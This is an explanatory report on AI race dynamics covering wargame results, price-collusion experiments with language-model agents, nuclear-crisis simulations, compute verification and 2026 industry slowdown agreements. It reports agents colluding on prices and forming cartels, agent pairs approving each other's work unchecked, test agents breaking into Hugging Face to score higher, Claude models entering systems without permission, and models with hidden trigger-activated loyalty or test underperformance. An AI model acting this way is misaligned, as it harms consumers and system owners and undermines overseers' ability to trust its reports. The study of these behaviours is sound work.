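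Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about a race to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses up to two policies, which can be anything the players think of, and decides what its AI researchers will work on. Teams commit to their choices before seeing the other teams' and may keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. When a team builds the most advanced AI, another roll determines whether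 it is safe.

The paper gives most frequencies in words:

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced one another when research was public | Almost always |
| States raced each other directly, often after trying to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them | A large minority of games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI together | A few games |
| Someone broke such an agreement | Usually |
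| The runner-up attacked the leader to stop it | Quite a few games |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered teams the option to delay. Company teams often spent much of the game telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners themselves near the end.

In the games, alliances mostly followed national borders. The Chinese government and Chinese companies acted almost as one team. American companies also sided with their government, but they wanted favours in return and hid more from it than Chinese companies hid from theirs. In quite a few games they agreed to build autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policies, though some refused. American companies were independent enough to restrain their government, but they often used that independence to bargain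 for advantages.

One team dominated less often than the designers' interest in a race might suggest. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, and many teams stole research. The world was no safer with several such teams, because each rolled separately for whether its AI was safe, and a single unsafe AI could make the game end badly. If three teams each had an 80% chance of building a safe AI, for example, the chance that all three were safe would be 51%.

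Games went better when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Last-minute negotiations usually failed. The facilitators came to think that the American and Chinese governments needed to guarantee each other's autonomy in advance, because a state that expected to lose its autonomy had a strong reason to attack.

The game's design probably accounts for some of the cheating. Nobody can punish a team after the last turn, so cartel theory predicts that agreements will break down near the end. In some games the facilitator also asked each party in secret whether it wanted to comply or defect, which may have given players the idea of defecting. The designers set AI progress to run faster than they expected in reality, although they later found the pace surprisingly realistic.

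Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. At least 39 games included people working or training in AI development or governance, but someone who works on AI policy in London may have little idea what a Chinese official would do. The results are better evidence of how agreements can fail than of how often they would fail.

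### AI agents that set prices

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple learning programs could keep prices high without instructions to collude. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different actions, keeps a running score for each and gradually chooses the highest-scoring ones more often. When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, then raised it again over several rounds. But these programs needed very long training and a competitor could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real businesses would use them.

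Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the same kind of market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If the appeal of a product at price *p* is A = e^((2 − p)/0.25), the first firm sells

100 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1)

units in each round, where the 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. This formula implies the following benchmarks:

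| Prices | Profit of each firm | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 22 and 22 | 6% |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 34 and 34 | 27% |
| One undercuts at 1.66, the other charges 1.92 | 41 and 20 | 16% |

At the monopoly price, a firm can gain about 7 by undercutting its rival once. If the rival then drops to the competitive price for good, the firm loses about 12 in every later round. High prices can therefore last even if a firm values next round's profit only 40% as much as this round's.

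Fish and colleagues gave each agent a prompt (written instructions) to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The agents could see the prices of the last 100 rounds and leave notes for themselves, but could communicate with each other only through prices. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 rounds per run. One prompt repeated that profit mattered most, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more.

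Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum. A manager could write either prompt with no thought of collusion, so a regulator who read it would probably find nothing wrong.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' notes. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.04, so notes about avoiding price wars do raise prices, but in this test they explained only a small part of the gap between 1.47 and 1.92. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts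 of their own over several rounds, much as the Q-learning programs had.

High prices also appeared when the researchers used the newer GPT-5.2, added random noise to the market, made demand unequal or paired different pricing algorithms. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, by Veras Neves and Bussmann, also found prices above the competitive level in a two-firm market, though the outcome varied between English and Portuguese.

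Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In an auction simulation described in the forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels without being told to. One agent proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". Banning communication would not be enough to prevent collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which AI-run firms that sold several products divided the markets between them without any direct contact.

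Differences between firms can weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that the less patient agent has more reason to undercut, as in ordinary cartels.

These markets leave out much of what breaks up real cartels. Fish and colleagues' main experiment has no new entrants, large buyers or offers of immunity. The experiments show that two AI agents can reach high prices on their own, which was in doubt before, but not how long those prices would last if a third company could enter the market.

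### AI agents in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

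Deterrence mostly failed. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and opponents backed down after a nuclear threat or strike only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated an already extreme move by GPT-5.2.

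GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games and often escalated sharply as time ran out. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. A firm or state that controlled advanced AI and thought a rival was about to gain a permanent lead would face a similar deadline, so its past restraint might be weak evidence of what it would do then.

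Models that believed each other's signals did not reliably keep the peace either. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but in more serious confrontations it usually went further than it had announced. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible and still fought to a finish in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2, which also trusted each other's signals, went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon.

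Payne told the models that they were trying to win a contest, and in some scenarios he told them that the opportunity might not come again. Each scenario also had its own story, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the plot. There were so few games that a few unusual ones could change the win rates a great deal.

A much larger study found less extreme choices. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios, varied the details and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. Gemini recommended actual use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers.

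The number of choices in each game explains part of the gap between 1.9% and 95%. The two sides made about 31 choices in total in an average game in Payne's study. If each choice carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the models and from the pressure of a long contest with a winner and a loser. People also escalate in such contests. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both human participants and models chose more severe actions in the second round of a geopolitical simulation than in the first.

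A model's choices also vary too much to be treated as a settled character. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted in Japanese than in English.

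### If AI holders let agents bargain for them

An AI agent can watch a rival's published prices all day and respond within seconds. *Institutional AI* describes how automated pricing combines monitoring and retaliation at this speed. Cartels are easier to sustain when members notice cheating quickly, so AI holders that let agents price their services could probably keep prices high even if they cared little about future profits.

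Agents would do less to enforce a promise to slow down research, because they can't react to a training run they can't see. Delegating to agents may therefore help firms or states collude on prices more than it helps them restrain one another, unless each also lets the others' agents inspect its data centres and internal models.

Fast retaliation is also dangerous when the evidence is unreliable. Suppose a monitoring system wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its checks. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then 11% with monthly checks and 97% with daily checks. If agents retaliate automatically, an agreement that everyone is keeping could collapse within months. In Payne's accidents, the other side could not tell an error from an attack. Holders could require a person to confirm each reported violation, but that would slow retaliation somewhat.

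The choice of agent could also decide who gains. Payne describes an earlier tournament he ran with Alloui-Cros, in which models played repeated games where each side could cooperate or cheat. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they lost heavily by doing so. A firm or state is unlikely to send such a trusting agent to negotiate with a rival, and it could train a tougher one. Experiments with ordinary commercial models may therefore underestimate how hard a purpose-built negotiator would bargain.

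Agents that inspect each other's work might also collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured approval. The pairs learned to approve work without verifying it, and often continued after Cahyono told them the reward had stopped. When a new agent replaced one of the pair, the remaining agent still approved some work unchecked. If the reward was still in place, the new agent started doing the same, even if it was a different model.

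This is worrying for any plan in which AI holders use agents to verify a safety agreement. The companies might want honest inspections and still get agents that approve each other's bad work, even though no human chose this. Wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, but a partial memory was often enough to sustain it. Fixing the fault that had made the rule impossible to follow also got the agents to start rejecting bad work again immediately. Cahyono could test this by planting faulty work, and a human inspector could do the same.

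## What rivals can verify about one another

A firm or state can restrain a rival only if it learns what the rival is doing while there is still time to respond. If detection takes too long, restraint can fail even when others are willing to act.

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to check, and internal models are much harder. If a developer cooperates, rivals may one day be able to verify what its training runs did, but nobody has a reliable way to tell whom a model will obey.

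### Chips and data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide because it has to get rid of heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out what a satellite could see of data centres of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

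The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test by Joshua Clymer, whose software found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. Electricity records are also poor at revealing small sites, because a site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-size business, and there are millions of those. A foreign state would also need the local power company's help to see the records.

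Rivals can start counting chips at the factory, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located the buildings that house only 15% of them. They expect much of the remainder to be traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They think nobody could rule out that a state was hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

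A hidden site of that size would not make its owner dominant. 100,000 chips are about 0.5% of the world total, so the owner would need software about 200 times as efficient as everyone else's to match their combined research effort. But the site could easily break an agreement that limits the size of training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is a reasonable assumption for an H100, a hidden site would reach those limits in these times:

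| Limit on a training run | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

Satellites and chip counts could therefore help enforce the loosest limit but would be little use for the tightest. Even the loosest limit will have to fall as algorithms improve, because developers will need less compute to reach the same dangerous capability.

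### What the chips were doing

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what it is used for, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early solution in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of every run. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from some of the chips and rerun parts of the training to check that the snapshots matched a declared run.

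The inspectors could get by with a small sample. If a fraction *f* of a developer's chips worked on a secret run, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips took part, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the developer owns 10,000 chips or 5 million. If only 1% took part, inspectors need to sample about 300 for the same chance.

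The harder problem is trusting what the chips record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines security features that some AI chips already have. *Secure boot* is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software, which could then sign a certificate of what the chip did. *Confidential computing* lets one party test another's model without either seeing the other's secrets. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic.

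Security features built into chips have a poor record against determined attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Rival states would have far greater resources and would be attacking chips in their own buildings. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that secure on-chip mechanisms were at least two years away.

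Baker and colleagues also consider devices that inspectors could attach to existing chips. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips, so inspectors could compare it with the work the developer declared. A power meter would let them estimate how much computing a site had done. If the declared work accounted for only 80% of the estimated total, they would ask about the rest.

An estimate accurate to within 5% would still let a company with 5 million chips hide the work of 250,000, more than SpaceX's Colossus 1 contains. Baker and colleagues expected that developers could get around both the built-in features and the attached devices until research made substantial progress. A year later, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the technical solutions as unfinished.

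### Hardware that enforces the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device called a flexHEG. It would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. The second processor could confirm that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

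The device could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run above a limit unless several states approved. The leading developer could even let another state run its best AI model on sealed chips. The developer could not later switch off the chips, and the other state could not open them to copy or alter the model. In the coalition model, the player with a power of 4 could reassure the player with 3 by giving it half a unit of power. Sealed chips would let a leader make that sort of transfer without revealing its methods.

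Whoever controlled the rules would have enormous power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device could stop working unless it received a software update about every three months. A government that controlled the updates could shut down the devices of a competitor, or of any country that displeased it. Requiring several governments to agree would protect each of them from the others, but they could still act together against everyone else.

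Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the FlexHEG design is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Cruder methods are available sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would have inspectors monitor how AI chips are used. If inspectors could not determine this with enough confidence, the owner would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. But owners would lose the use of their chips, so few would agree to this unless they were badly frightened.

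People can report violations that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence the methods closest to being ready, though they can't say how well these would work. Much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each of them has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 50 people know, there is a 78% chance that at least one will report it. Having AI systems do most of the work would make rulers less dependent on people, but it would also leave fewer people who could report a violation. If only five know, the chance falls to 14%.

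| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centres | Small or well-hidden sites, and what any site is doing | In use |
| Chip tracking | Who owns most chips | Smuggled chips, and how owners use the rest | Researchers estimate ownership; no international register |
| Chip security features | Which programs and models a chip ran | Anything a skilled attacker can falsify | Early versions exist, but are probably breakable |
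| Network taps and power meters | Work that the developer did not declare | Work within the margin of error | Proposed |
| FlexHEGs | Compliance with precise rules | Older chips without the device | Design only |
| Inspectors | Whether chips are present and switched on | Sites that they don't know about | Routine for nuclear plants; by invitation at AI companies |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Potentially anything | Secrets that few people know | Available, but unreliable |

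### Models that stay inside the company

Even proof that a developer had obeyed every rule about compute would not show what its best model could do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to release less of their best AI. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive staff at an AI company, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the developer as a researcher than as a product, especially if competitors could also buy it. The paper warned that a company could accumulate power without anyone outside noticing.

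In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released. Rivals can't use satellites to distinguish such a model from its predecessor, since both may run on the same declared chips in the same building. They can test a model only from the day it is released.

Rivals that look only at releases can also misjudge how fast a developer is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with steady progress, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but that progress had clearly sped up when internal models were included.

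Stix and colleagues recommend that developers document a model's abilities and safeguards before their own staff start using it, and share the documents with selected employees and government agencies. The government could offer access to energy and better security in exchange. They also read more than 20 laws and bills and found that, in most, "deploy" could be interpreted to include internal use. Regulators might therefore already be able to demand some of this information. But the information would go to the developer's own government, and competitors and rival states would learn little from it.

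### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest any independent group has come to publicly measuring internal models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

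METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, mostly ones that a computer can grade, so it may not apply to messier work. METR's main public evidence is an index of test scores, which had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The uncertainty was wide, and METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 up to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's own contribution to the research explained about 80% of the current acceleration.

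If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both compute and software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding software improvements takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of software improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so Anthropic would need four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra settles on about ten times, because each new idea takes more work to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

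Cotra's figure is a rough guess, but it illustrates why rivals would want to know what happens inside a company. Rivals could not have measured that figure from Anthropic's released models.

METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and making models safer, a figure that anyone policing an agreement to slow down would probably want.

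The assessment would also have been too imprecise to enforce a strict limit. If Anthropic had promised not to exceed 1.5 times its earlier pace, estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 could not have shown whether it had kept the promise. They are still much better than no independent estimate.

METR also compared its findings with what Anthropic had told the public in August. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

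Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers the wrong impression. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR (2026) had also found that the evidence in the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. That evidence included a staff survey.

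METR's review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the 15 July date of the models in question. Under the cartel condition, three developers could tolerate a lag that long if they expected a breakthrough in two years, but not if they expected it in six months. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### Whom a model obeys

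A developer could train a model to obey its chief executive over everyone else, or a government could secretly have one trained to help it stay in power. Such training may affect the balance of power more than the model's capabilities do, especially if the police or the army rely on the model.

Tests are poorly suited to detecting hidden loyalty in a rival's model. A model might behave impeccably until it received a secret phrase, and six words chosen from a list of 10,000 can form 10²⁴ phrases, too many to try. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that still work when a developer has trained the model to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. Hidden loyalty is at least as hard to test for, because the tester has to guess the situation in which it would show.

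Inspectors could look for signs of a model's loyalty in its training records. The chip certificates that Baker and colleagues describe could, if they were secure, prove which code and data produced a model, and that the model a government bought was the one inspectors had examined. But the developer would have to let the inspectors look, and they would still have to recognise the suspicious examples among an enormous amount of data. For now, a rival's best evidence about a model's loyalty probably comes from the people who trained it.

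### Should competitors test each other's models?

Elon Musk has suggested that AI companies inspect one another. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his argument that competitors could review a new model for "a week or two" and would have an incentive to keep each other honest. Musk thinks government officials would struggle to judge whether a model was safe to release unless they had deep technical knowledge.

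Competitors have unusual skill at finding faults in one another's models and a strong motive to look for them. OpenAI's engineers, for example, know how models like Anthropic's go wrong because their own go wrong in similar ways, and they would be glad to find an embarrassing fault. In 2025, the two companies tested each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published what they found.

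But a competitor also gains by reporting faults that don't exist. If a two-week delay costs a developer $100 million in sales and the reviewer wins a quarter of those sales, a dubious objection earns the reviewer $25 million. The reviewer could also use its access to copy the model. The Shanghai researchers described earlier built their training set from about 5,000 of o1's answers, and a laboratory could collect many times that number in two weeks. Musk's AI company trails the leaders, so it would learn more from their models than they would learn from its models.

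With only a few leading developers, each would review the others' models repeatedly and could approve faulty ones in return for the same favour. Customers would then trust the approval more than they should.

Some of these motives are easy to counter. Reviewers' objections could be allowed to delay a release only if a neutral evaluator reproduced the fault, and the developer could limit how many questions a reviewer asked the model. Confidential computing could hide most of the model's answers from the reviewer, although a reviewer that saw only a pass or a fail would find it harder to explore anything unexpected. It is harder to prevent reviewers from trading leniency, but the evaluator could plant known faults in some models and see which reviewers failed to report them, much as Cahyono did with AI agents.

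Musk's proposal covers only models awaiting release, which is its biggest gap. A developer could avoid review by keeping its strongest model internal, and a strict review would give it another reason to do so. To restrain a leader, rivals would have to test its models before its own staff used them for research, and no leading developer has much reason to let a competitor do that.

### What openness gives away

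As Anthropic's redactions illustrate, the evidence that would best convince rivals that a developer is keeping to a limit may also reveal how to catch up. A follower might welcome this, but the leader has the most to lose from inspection and is also the one the others most need to inspect.

Information can also help rivals do harm. A hostile state could use a full register of data centres to choose targets for sabotage, and a price cartel could use figures on how much compute each company devotes to customers to catch members that expand their sales. Even revealing only how fast a company is improving can backfire, because a competitor that learns Anthropic is improving twice as fast can take more risks to keep up instead of pressing it to slow down. In the race model, teams that could see one another's capability but had no agreement took more risks, so it is probably safer to agree on limits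 before revealing much about capability.

The risk of disclosure depends on what firms or states disclose. Satellites can already find the largest data centres, so declaring them reveals little. Training methods and model weights are far more valuable to a competitor, but inspectors often don't need to publish either. They could confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing anything else.

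Someone still has to check the details, or build hardware to check them, and both sides have to trust the result. METR had that role at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

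## What AI firms did when they agreed to slow down in 2026

Between July and December 2026, the heads of several leading AI firms said that AI development should slow down. Most of them called this *pacing*, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than competition would lead them to. They soon agreed that outsiders should inspect their work, but they never agreed on how much any of them would slow down.

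### From the July statement to Amodei's essay

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all slowed down.

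On 28 July, employees of the leading firms published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Nearly half of the first-day signatories worked at Anthropic, which also endorsed the statement as a company (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for one. The tools would then be available if slowing down ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

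Some signatories wanted to move sooner. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped developers would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. By early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected voluntary slowdowns to become common while the industry still lacked shared safety standards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes his view that no developer could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

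A few days later, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The Hugging Face break-in had also shown that a large group of agents could cooperate on attacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the internet.

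Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He now thinks today's models are a rich source of evidence. If a slowdown gave researchers even a year or two more, he argues, they could improve *alignment* (how reliably a model does what its developers intend) and greatly reduce the danger.

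### What the firms promised

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to admit *embedded evaluators*. These outside assessors would have continuing, employee-like access to the company, including offices, badges and company laptops. They could examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in much the same way.

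The second step was for AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this would need government support for legal reasons, mainly competition law. The third was an agreement with authoritarian governments. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he ranked a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the easiest of the possible terms, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement as among the hardest.

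Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage under a speed limit, which he compares to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. The lead formula supports this if both sides comply. Suppose one country's AI does four times as much research as another's, and both then halve their rate of progress. The ratio stays at four, and the weaker country needs twice as long to reach the stronger one's present level. But if only the stronger country slows down, the ratio shrinks every month.

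Other firms replied warmly but committed to less than the headlines suggested. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. But Huamani reports that by "pacing" Altman meant that safety checks take time, so progress would be slower than it could have been. By that definition, any developer that tests its models properly is already pacing. Hassabis said the direction was right and the details needed work. Musk reposted the essay and added, "Dario is right."

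On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the standards body that Hassabis had proposed in July. He had modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would have to hire scarce experts and pay for large-scale testing.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* later reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group, reportedly named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. By contrast, the brokers' authority in finance answers to a federal regulator and can ban people from the industry, so its members have to take it seriously. An AI standards body without such backing could publish a critical report on a member or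 expel it, but the member could still go on training models.

The firms left out most of what would make a slowdown enforceable. They specified no maximum rate of progress, no limit on the compute anyone could use for research, and no test result that would require everyone to stop. They also didn't say what would happen to a firm if its evaluators found it had broken the agreement. No Chinese developer took part.

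### Who refused, and why

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He said each developer already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because it would face "significant liability" if they caused harm. Liability gives a company reason to prevent ordinary accidents, since the victims can sue. It gives less reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed what the company could pay, because the company can't lose more than it owns. Amodei and Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) both want to keep liability but think it can't ensure safety alone.

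Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. He argued that a company should take its time until it is confident in its product, and that it can be both safe and innovative. He also called talk of extinction irresponsible and unscientific. The market argument is weakest for models that companies use only internally, because customers never try them.

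Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was more sympathetic. He welcomed deliberate pacing and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he objected to control by "a handful of entities" and wanted other countries, academics and the rest of the industry to take part. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American firms of forming a cartel, a charge the next section examines.

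These positions mostly match the companies' interests. A slowdown would help Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their lead, while Meta would have less chance to catch up and Nvidia might sell fewer chips. Musk is the exception, because he supported slowing down even though his AI company trails the leaders, although SpaceX also earns about a third of its revenue from Anthropic. A self-interested argument can still be correct, but the three leaders' support is weaker evidence of restraint than a trailing company's would be, because a slowdown benefits them.

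### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI, with six companies. He had earlier dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman.

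Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

- monitor the models' abilities and alignment, and make sure they do not hack into other systems
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- have an independent outsider check it as well
- have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this and make sure that the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The clause about hacking followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures during testing.

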